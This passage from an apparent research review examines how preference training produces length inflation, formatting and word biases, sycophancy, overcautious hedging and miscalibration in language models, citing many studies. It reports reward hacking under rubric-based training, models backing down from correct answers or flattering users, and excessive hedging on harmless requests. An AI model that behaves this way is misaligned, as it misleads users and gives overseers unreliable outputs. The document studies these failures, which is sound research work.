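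Changing the data gave the clearest evidence of the problem's source. The researchers balanced the Stack pairs so that the longer answer was preferred half the time at each length difference. The resulting model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and it beat the standard PPO model in 57% of comparisons. Balancing worked less well on RLCD, where the correlation between reward and length was still 0.62.

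### Newer reward models

Developers have since tried to train this bias out of reward models, sometimes too thoroughly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a correct answer and an incorrect one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average), plus a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. Padding shouldn't affect how often a reward model prefers the correct answer to the incorrect one.

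The oldest of the five models scored 49.5%, about chance, when the correct answers were short and 83.7% when they were padded, so it was rewarding the padding. The four newer models scored between 7.5 and 25 percentage points lower when the correct answers were padded. The worst affected fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, so it often rated a short wrong answer above a long right one.

Training against such a reward model can lengthen answers, though one might expect it to shorten them. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used one of those four newer models to train Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained it with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto, the average answer doubled from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, while the score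 rose from 77.2 to 90.6.

The two results are compatible because the maths test isolates the effect of padding. In open-ended chat, longer answers often contain more, so the reward can rise with length because of content as well as bias. On RewardBench 2, a broad collection of prompts, Fein and colleagues found that this reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the oldest model. A school maths test may therefore be a poor guide to how length affects the reward on the prompts used in training.

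Li and colleagues also showed that the doubling was unnecessary. They multiplied each answer's reward by

1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group),

with α = 0.33. An answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%. The more common remedy subtracts a penalty for length, but then a model can gain by being brief even when its answer is bad. Under multiplication, brevity earns little unless the answer is good. Trained this way, Qwen3-8B scored 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens.

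Ordinary GRPO raised the smaller Qwen3-4B's Arena-Hard-Auto score from 66.6 to 85.8 but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, from 40.1 to 33.9. Of the two score changes, only the drop on AlpacaEval suggested that the training had gone too far. The model's answers on that benchmark also grew from 737 tokens to 1,993.

### Length-controlled evaluation

AlpacaEval has a model answer 805 prompts, and a judge model compares each answer with one from a baseline model. In its original form, a developer could raise the win rate just by making answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, which *RainbowPO* (2024) describes. The evaluator fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

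log-odds of a win = effect of the model + effect of the length difference + effect of the instruction.

It then works out what the win rate would have been with no difference in length. If a model wins 60% of comparisons, and its extra length accounts for 0.3 of the log-odds, its corrected win rate is about 53%. (These numbers are illustrative.)

The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on anonymous pairs of answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. But Arena voters also tend to favour longer answers. In a sample of about 50,000 votes, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160.

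Length still affects the score after the correction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) told a single model to write at different lengths, and its corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. This kind of regression also attributes to length the effects of anything that tends to accompany it, including useful detail. The correction makes comparisons between models fairer, but developers can't use it to determine whether a model's answers are too long. Correcting for length during training has limits too, since quality still declined in the DPO experiments described earlier.

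### Lists, bold text and emojis

The Arena figures come from Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), who looked for similar biases in formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. Among the Arena votes, 38.8% of preferred answers contained a list, compared with 31.7% of rejected ones, and 7.6% contained bold text, compared with 4.5%. Better answers might have used more formatting, so to rule that out for machine judges, the researchers paired formatted answers with copies that differed only in having the formatting removed. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 87% and the one with a list 76%. The study found no comparable preference for emojis in people, so a model that learns from GPT-4's judgments could start adding emojis that its users never asked for.

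Very little data is needed to create a bias towards lists. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair that contained lists from a preference dataset, and a reward model trained on the rest chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, or roughly 100 pairs, the reward model chose lists 71.5% of the time. At 0.7%, it chose them 77.5% of the time.

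After DPO training with these reward models, at a tilt strength of 10, a Llama chat model used more lists and bold text. This happened even with the reward model that was neutral about lists, perhaps because answers with lists tended to have other features that scored well.

The amount of bias also depended on when the model generated its training answers. In one version of DPO it generated them all before training began, while in another it generated fresh answers in each of three rounds. After 20,000 prompts, the second version showed about as much bias as the first did after 60,000, and further rounds added more. The amount of formatting in a model's answers is therefore a poor guide to how much preference training it had. The Llama chat model also used both kinds of formatting heavily before this experiment began, so someone who saw only the final model's answers could not tell how much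 the last round of training had added.

### Overused words

Since 2023, words such as "delve" and "intricate" have become much more common in scientific abstracts. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts for words whose use had jumped since 2020 without an obvious reason, and kept the 21 that ChatGPT also used more than human authors did. The training text is an unlikely source of these words, because they were much rarer in Wikipedia, news and earlier abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing. Some commentators had suggested that the words came from the English of the people who rate answers, for example in Nigeria, but a collection of regional varieties of English did not support this.

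Their own test of raters was inconclusive. People seemed wary of abstracts that opened with "delve", perhaps because the word was already notorious.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base model and the finished assistant version of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 abstracts. "Nuanced" was 84 times as common in the assistant's text, but that ratio is unreliable because the base model used the word only about once in 2.3 million words. The increase for the verb "underscore" is more reliable. It appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 125 times per million in the assistant's, a factor of 29.

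They then generated many abstracts from the same notes and picked 30 pairs of nearly equal length, in which one abstract had many of the assistant's favourite words and the other had few. They left out abstracts with the best-known "AI words", including "delve". They recruited 400 people, mostly in African countries, to resemble the workforce that AI companies often hire for rating. In the 4,039 ratings left after excluding careless participants, raters chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically significant preference.

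It is unclear whether the volunteers' preference is strong enough to explain a 29-fold increase. A win rate of 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. At a tilt strength of 10, the ideal trained model would use the favoured words about 2.6 times as often. A 29-fold increase would take a tilt of about 35, and since each favoured abstract contained many such words, the gap for any one of them is probably even smaller. Meta's raters may have had a stronger preference than these volunteers, or the reward model may have exaggerated a weak one, as happened with length. But the assistant had also been through supervised fine-tuning, and example answers full of "underscore" would have the same effect. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most likely cause and know of no evidence that the other differences between the two models matter. Their experiment shows that raters prefer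 these words, but not that this preference explains the size of the increase. Developers can check the cause directly, as OpenAI did with its models' overuse of goblins (covered later).

### Length without preference training

Answers also get longer under verifiable-reward training, where there is no judge to prefer long ones. One explanation is that the original GRPO algorithm divides each answer's contribution to the training signal by the number of tokens in it. A wrong answer of 100 tokens then gets a penalty of 1/100 on each token, while a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets only 1/1,000. Because training penalises each token of a long wrong answer less, wrong answers get longer. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

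*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this bias in GRPO and in many open-source versions of PPO. It suggested that the bias partly explains why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers kept getting longer, which many people had taken as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the remedy, which is to stop dividing by length.

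Researchers disagree about how much the division matters. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on number puzzles and found that its wrong answers got much longer while its correct ones got only slightly longer. When they trained on correct answers alone, length stayed roughly constant. That fits the explanation, but leaving out the wrong answers also changes training in other ways. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that in GRPO the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly cancel, and that the bias becomes serious only in a later variant, GSPO.

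Li and colleagues' results suggest that the division can't be the only cause, since the objective they give for GRPO doesn't include it. In their verifiable-reward experiments, answers to a standard set of maths problems still grew from 3,994 tokens to 5,006, while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. On harder competition problems, the same model's answers became more accurate and shrank from 13,213 tokens to 11,079. So verifiable rewards don't always lengthen answers, and when they do, the extra text may not improve accuracy.

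Answers lengthened most under rubric-based training, in which a language model checks each answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt, such as "lists at least three symptoms". In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions, and its average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content, so adding another fact or disclaimer was nearly always worth trying.

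Imitation can also make answers longer. At Amazon, as noted earlier, answers had already grown longer during supervised fine-tuning. A reward model can also pass on another model's style. Fein and colleagues found that reward models gave slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached absolute values of 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. If a habit spread this way, the model would learn it during preference training, but it would still come from another model.

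Even where preference training causes long answers, its strength may matter less than the reward. Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty, which cuts the tilt strength from 25 to about 8. On WebGPT, the average answer shrank from 230 tokens to 120, close to its starting length. On Stack it shrank only from 257 to 250, and on RLCD it grew slightly, from 94 to 97.

### Telling padding from substance

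Longer answers are sometimes better, so a word count alone can't identify a fault. It helps to count the claims too. Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the factual claims from their model's answers at eight points in training and checked how many were wrong. As answers to a given question met more of the "include this" criteria, they contained more claims and more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed, so the extra text did add information.

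Readers may still not want the trained model's answers. The researchers asked three leading models to rate the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric. Completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but conciseness fell from 5.7 to 2.8, relevance from 5.9 to 4.8 and overall quality from 4.9 to 3.9. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78%.

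A good measure would therefore count the correct, relevant claims in an answer and compare that count with the answer's length. If the length doubles but the count stays the same, the added text is padding. If the count doubles too, the added text is informative, but a judge with no reason to favour completeness would still need to assess whether the reader wanted it.

Counting claims can overrate an answer that mentions ten topics and explains none. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in preference models, tests for a preference for such answers. It had a model rewrite an answer to touch on many aspects of the topic without detail, then rewrite that version to go deeper into the most relevant aspect at roughly the same length. A judge who prefers the broad version is responding to the appearance of coverage, and a correction for length would not catch this because the two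 versions are about equally long.

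## Sycophancy

Sycophancy is harder to measure than length because agreeing with someone is often the right thing to do. It led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 (covered later), and researchers usually attribute it to preference training.

### When agreement is a fault

Suppose users are right in 70% of the claims they make, and a model confirms every correct claim and corrects every mistake. The model agrees with users 70% of the time but is never sycophantic. A test that counted all agreement as sycophancy would rate it as more sycophantic than a model that agreed or disagreed by tossing a coin.

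*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement. A model is sycophantic if it endorses a claim, a preference or a user's view of themselves when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Other researchers use the word differently, and *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) calls it a fragmented construct. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes between going along with a false factual claim, with a user's judgement and with a user's emotional state. A tester can look up whether the user was right only when the claim is factual.

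### The common tests

In a stated-opinion test, the user gives a short biography and a view, then asks the model to choose between two positions. A model that ignored these details would agree with the user about half the time.

In a suggested-answer test, the user adds a guess to a factual question, as in the prompts of Shapira and colleagues. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran this test on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A wrong guess lowered accuracy by up to 27%, and the largest drop was in Llama 2.

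Sharma and colleagues ran an "Are you sure?" test, in which the user objects to the model's answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. They also asked assistants to comment on texts that the user claimed to like or dislike, and to analyse famous poems that the user had credited to the wrong poet. The assistants gave more positive feedback on texts the user claimed to like, and they often repeated the wrong attribution even though they could name the right poet when asked.

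Models sometimes change their answers for reasons other than pressure from the user. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave models an earlier verdict on a moral question, then had the user either object or make a neutral remark about looking at the question again. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, the open model OLMo 3 7B had a 46% chance of dropping the verdict after the neutral remark. A tester who only had the user object would have counted such changes as sycophancy.

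A low rate of changed answers can mislead too. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measure how far the model's own answer is ahead of the one the user suggests:

lead = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer),

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it.

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. The lead is the difference between the natural logs of the two answers' probabilities, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that difference. If the model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the suggested one 5%, the lead is 2.9, and a push of 2 doesn't change the answer. If the probabilities are 60% and 20%, the lead is 1.1, and the same push changes the answer. In the open models that Yao and colleagues tested, training after the base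 stage made the typical lead two to twenty times larger. When the user suggested an answer along with the question, the finished models switched less often than their base versions because they were more confident in their own answers, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as much.

### Are base models sycophantic?

Language models can be sycophantic before any preference training, which suggests that such training isn't the only cause. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models of different sizes, with different amounts of RLHF, matched their answers to a user's stated opinions. Sycophancy increased sharply with model size but depended little on the number of RLHF steps, and was present even at zero steps. The researchers found this worrying but perhaps to be expected, since people who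 talk to each other on sites such as Reddit often share the same views.

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist found this surprising and ran the questions about language research on OpenAI's models, using 200 to 400 questions for each.

| Model | Training | Average probability of agreeing with the user |
|---|---|---|
| curie (small) | Base model | 48% |
| davinci | Base model | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | Base model | 57% |
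| davinci-instruct-beta | Supervised fine-tuning | 53% |
| text-curie-001 (small) | Fine-tuned on highly rated samples | 46% |
| text-davinci-001 | Fine-tuned on highly rated samples | 60% |
| text-davinci-002 | Fine-tuned on highly rated samples | 95% |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning | 93% |

The base models agreed with the user about 50% of the time, without the steep rise with size that Perez and colleagues had seen. Two later OpenAI models agreed almost every time, and the more sycophantic of them, text-davinci-002, had no reinforcement learning. Human preferences may still have contributed, because keeping only the samples that people rate highly is also a form of optimization, much like best-of-n. But text-davinci-001 had the same kind of training and reached only 60%, so the kind of training can't explain the difference. Nostalgebraist suggested that OpenAI may have used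 different feedback data.

Small differences in method don't seem to explain the disagreement. The base models still came out near 50% when nostalgebraist changed the end of the prompt to match Anthropic's format, and when he counted the questions on which agreement was the more likely answer. Anthropic's "zero steps" model may not have been a base model. In an earlier Anthropic recipe, RLHF started from a model already trained to behave as if its prompt contained fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. A model trained that way could have picked up agreeableness from the conversations. But the paper describes the zero-step models as pretrained language models. The two companies' base models may also have just been different.

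### Deferring and backing down

Later work suggests that researchers were using "sycophancy" for two behaviours. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. Every base model already gave weight to a claim in its prompt, and more to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Further training mostly kept this ranking.

Preference training was not consistently responsible for models backing down when a user disagreed. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that the researchers could test mostly kept their answers. Every finished model backed down more often than its base version, and the finished models did so more than half the time on the answers they held least firmly. In Tülu 3, this tendency was strongest after supervised fine-tuning and then weakened, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every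 stage.

This distinction can't settle the argument between Perez and nostalgebraist, who used the same test. Researchers also disagree about whether base models defer to claims in the prompt. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, including suggested answers and wrongly worked examples. They counted the cases in which a model switched from the right answer to the wrong one the cue pointed to. Llama 3.1's base model produced 11 such cases and its chat version about 5,950. Three other model families showed a similar contrast. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) suggests that comparing base and finished models in a chat format can make it look as if later training created the behaviour. But Yao and colleagues tried both formats on several of the same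 models and found that the format neither created nor removed the behaviour, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

Qwen 2.5 was the exception in Gupta's study. Its base model gave in to cues more often than its chat version, possibly because Qwen's developers had used earlier chat models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Huang and Cai saw something similar in OLMo 3. When its developers added instruction-style data late in pretraining, the extra chance that an opposing opinion would overturn a verdict rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps. A recent base model may therefore have already learned from assistant-like text, so its sycophancy is weak evidence of the effect of training on ordinary web text.

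### Which stage adds sycophancy

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with published checkpoints after each stage of training, using stated opinions, requests for personal advice and objections to factual answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase after fine-tuning, 11.7 points on stated opinions, came from OLMo 3's verifiable-reward stage.

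Yang and colleagues show that the sycophancy appeared before their three models' preference training, but they can't rule out that it came from the preference training of other models. Stronger models that had already been through preference training wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning examples, and the three models may have learned sycophancy by imitating them.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a large effect of preference training. In OLMo 3, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned under pressure rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. On the factual test that Yang and colleagues used, the same stage added only 3.3 points, so the measured effect depends heavily on the choice of questions and objections.

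In the DPO data, preferred answers endorsed the user's position slightly less often than rejected ones did, and when exactly one answer in a pair accepted a false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time. Training on this data still made the model sycophantic because of which models had written the answers. In about half of the pairs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had written the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one the rejected answer, and the larger model backed down 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the labels were swapped so that the small model's answers were preferred.

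DPO evidently taught the model to resemble one writer more and the other less, even in situations that the pairs didn't cover. Sycophancy grew with the number of pairs, and it took at least 75,000 pairs to reach the level of the released DPO checkpoint, yet the data contained almost no flattering answers that a developer could have removed. Tülu 3's preference data came from a broad pool of models, and on the same test its sycophancy fell slightly during preference training.

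An average score also doesn't show which questions a model yields on. Across 30 open model lineages, Huang and Cai found that yielding usually appeared before post-training, which then raised or lowered the average modestly. This included backing down, which Yao and colleagues rarely saw in base models, but Huang and Cai supplied the verdicts that the models had to defend. Each model's own post-training mostly determined which questions it yielded on. Two models trained from the same base can have similar scores but fail on different questions, so a short test could easily rank them in the wrong order.

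### What human judges prefer

Sharma and colleagues looked for a bias towards sycophancy in human preference judgments. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. They then used a logistic regression to predict people's choices from these features. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, though people also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

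The researchers then collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the endorsements, since each was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a reward model, while the correction gave no details. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Human judges also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was hard to recognize.

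Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-n sampling reduced two of the measured kinds of sycophancy: adopting the user's suggested answer and repeating the user's mistake about a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repeated mistakes both increased. Sycophancy was already present when that stage began, and training against the reward model did not remove it. These mixed effects are roughly what one would expect from the reward gaps that Shapira and colleagues measured, which favoured the user's mistake on a minority of prompts.

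### The Meta study

The regression on Anthropic's data did not separate agreement with correct claims from agreement with wrong ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader to separate them. It first labels the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid, unsupported or contested. It then rates the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags answers that don't challenge a claim when they should. The grader matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 examples, and expert judgments on 93% of another 99.

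They applied it to votes from Chatbot Arena and to two other sets of human preferences, HH-RLHF (the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues used) and Community Alignment (choices by people in five countries). The last row of the table is calculated from the others and leaves out ties.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
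| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Wins for the more agreeable answer, without ties | 59% | 59% | 52% |

The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, they were +14.5%, +14.2% and +4.1%. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was only +3.4% in HH-RLHF and −2.3% in Community Alignment, but +23.4% in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them.

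That conclusion fairly describes the judges, but training on their choices could still produce sycophancy. A 59% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.36, which is large enough for hard training on the reward to turn the preference into a habit. Rewarding appropriate agreement can also teach inappropriate agreement, as when models in the arithmetic experiment described earlier learned to follow wrong hints. The Meta researchers recognize that models may learn a broad link between agreement and reward, but they did not train a model on these datasets to test this.

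Researchers trained models on scores from an automated judge and built SycoDrift to test them. The test has 3,298 messages written to draw inappropriate agreement, each tailored to one of 953 fictional users. They asked Claude Opus to write scoring rubrics for 20 values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, once on a rubric that emphasized the value and once on a rubric that favoured its opposite.

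After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under the emphasized rubrics, 37.9% under a neutral rubric and 36.9% under the opposite rubrics. It was higher under the emphasized rubric than the opposite one for all 20 values, and the average difference grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. This is good evidence that further optimization can amplify a bias in the judge, although the effect was small and the researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, some rubrics raised sycophancy and others lowered it.

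Adding a stored description of the user to the prompt, as many assistants do, had a larger effect without any training. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the fictional user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

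The fictional users expressed their views more plainly than real people do, so the researchers expect a smaller effect in ordinary use. The two experiments also don't show that profiles matter more than training, because the training result comes from one small model. But a user who tests an assistant from a personal account may be measuring the effect of a stored profile. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages whose writers seemed open to it.

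### Seeking approval or avoiding conflict

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that the model has learned to seek approval. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) tested whether this is true of Google's Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to adopt three personas, one that agreed with people out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. Across 948 situations involving social pressure, they compared the model's internal activations under each persona with those under a neutral prompt.

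By default, the model's activations were closest to those of the conflict-avoiding persona 85% of the time and the approval-seeking persona 7% of the time. But its text resembled the approval-seeking persona's answers 54% of the time and the conflict-avoiding persona's 21%. Someone who read only the answers would probably have described the model as approval-seeking.

The activations don't reveal a motive, and Jain and colleagues warn against treating their labels as psychological descriptions. The result may mean only that an instruction to avoid conflict changes this model's activations less than an instruction to seek approval does. Jain and colleagues suggest that RLHF made conflict avoidance the default, but they studied only one finished model and did not compare it with its base version.

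## Hedging and overconfidence

Critics blame preference training both for answers full of caveats and for answers that sound overconfident. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 could be confidently wrong, and that RLHF could leave OpenAI's models "excessively hedging" on harmless requests.

The same model can hedge too much on some questions and be overconfident on others. Under the covariance rule, if the reward favours caution on questions about drug doses and assurance on trivia, harder training will increase both. OpenAI traced such faults partly to instructions that left too much unspecified for raters. It then had GPT-4 grade answers against written rules. This let OpenAI reward the model for answering requests known to be safe. Outright refusal, the extreme form of caution, has its own section.

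A hedge is a fault only if the answer didn't need one. Judging that requires comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy.

### Measuring calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts answers into bins by confidence and computes

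ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |share correct − average confidence|.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It has 95% confidence in 60 of its answers, of which 45 are correct (75%), and 65% confidence in the other 40, of which 26 are correct (65%). The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 percentage points, all of it from overconfidence in the first group.

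A model's confidence can far exceed its accuracy. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time.

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without being able to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero. A model that always reports 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its share of wrong answers, so it will seem better calibrated on easier questions.

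### Probabilities and words

"Confidence" can mean the probability that a model assigns to an answer, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test. It can also mean the certainty expressed in its reply, such as "I'm 90% sure" or "perhaps", which is normally the only kind users see.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern in models' internal activations that tracked fairly accurately whether an answer was correct. The pattern that tracked stated confidence was almost unrelated to it, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). Overconfident wording is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information about its likely mistakes.

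Preference training can also distort a model's probabilities when judges don't care about wording. Suppose a calibrated reference model gives one option a probability of 70%, and the reward model scores that option one point above the others. At a tilt strength of 2, the ideal trained model gives it 95%. If the reward model always gives the higher score to the option the reference model already rated most likely, accuracy stays at 70% and the trained model is overconfident by 25 points.

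### Before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is the best-known evidence that post-training can make a model's confidence less accurate. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the probabilities that the pretrained model assigned to the four options closely matched how often those options were correct. After post-training, they matched much less closely. The comparison didn't test how confident the model's wording was, and it doesn't separate the effect of preference training from that of the other post-training stages.

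Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why a base model should be calibrated. Pretraining penalizes a model according to the probability it gave to the real text. If scaling some of its probabilities up or down would match the data better, that would also lower the penalty, so training tends to remove such errors. Preference training applies no comparable pressure. Even a calibrated base model makes mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues show that this applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If, say, 20% of those facts appeared only once in training, the model should get at least roughly 20% of them wrong.

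Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, which suggests that preference training should harm calibration more. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This is more direct evidence about preference training than OpenAI's comparison, although it covers only versions of one model.

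In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six newer open models on MMLU. They measured the probabilities the models gave to the answer options, and also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. The table gives the ECE in percentage points.

| Model | Probabilities, base | Probabilities, finished | Stated percentage, base | Stated percentage, finished |
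|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 17 | 35 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 11 | 17 | 41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 24 | 45 | 65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4 | 14 | 40 | 68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | 42 | 46 | 71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 25 | 52 | 68 |

Every finished model was worse than its base version on both measures. The finished Gemma 3 4B got 58% of the questions right, so its error of 42 points is the same as if it had been certain of every answer. The stated percentages come from a harsher test, in which the researchers asked about each of the four options, including the three wrong ones. Full confidence in every option would give an error of 75 points, and several finished models came close. But the base models were already bad at stating percentages, so later training can't be the whole cause of overconfident wording.

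The way a tester asks also affects a model's measured confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer either as the model's own or as the user's. On average, models' confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was presented as their own, depending on the measure used.

Developers can repair much of the damage to calibration after preference training. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's expected calibration error fell from 21% to 7% after a correction that used a small base model's confidence as a guide. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compared four training methods and found that DPO gave the worst calibration and that further fine-tuning improved it. A well-calibrated model may therefore have had heavy preference training followed by a repair.

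### Do reward models favour confident wording?

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took answers from a standard test set for reward models and added a line stating a confidence from 0 to 10. When two copies of an answer differed only in that number, the reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher score, even if the answer was bad.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO and measured its stated confidence on six test sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They describe ordinary PPO as making calibration worse, but the Llama model's ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. Some of that improvement came from higher accuracy. On school maths problems with reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and the ECE fell from 44 to 26 points. A model that claimed near-certainty both before and after training would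 have had similar ECEs at those accuracy levels.

Ordinary PPO was also a poor test of the mechanism, because the training prompts didn't include a request for a confidence score, so few responses contained one for the reward model to score highly. In another run, the researchers added this request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model. The ECE was higher than under ordinary PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a test of common sense, it rose from 17 to 22 points while accuracy barely changed, and the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance. When the researchers retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence only on good answers, the ECE on that test dropped to 12 points. This supports the proposed cause, because changing the reward reversed the effect.

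### Judges who dislike "I think"

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how an open reward model scored answers to questions about capital cities when they included phrases such as "I'm certain it's" or "perhaps it's". The model penalized both confident and uncertain phrases, but uncertain ones much more. Plain replies averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86.

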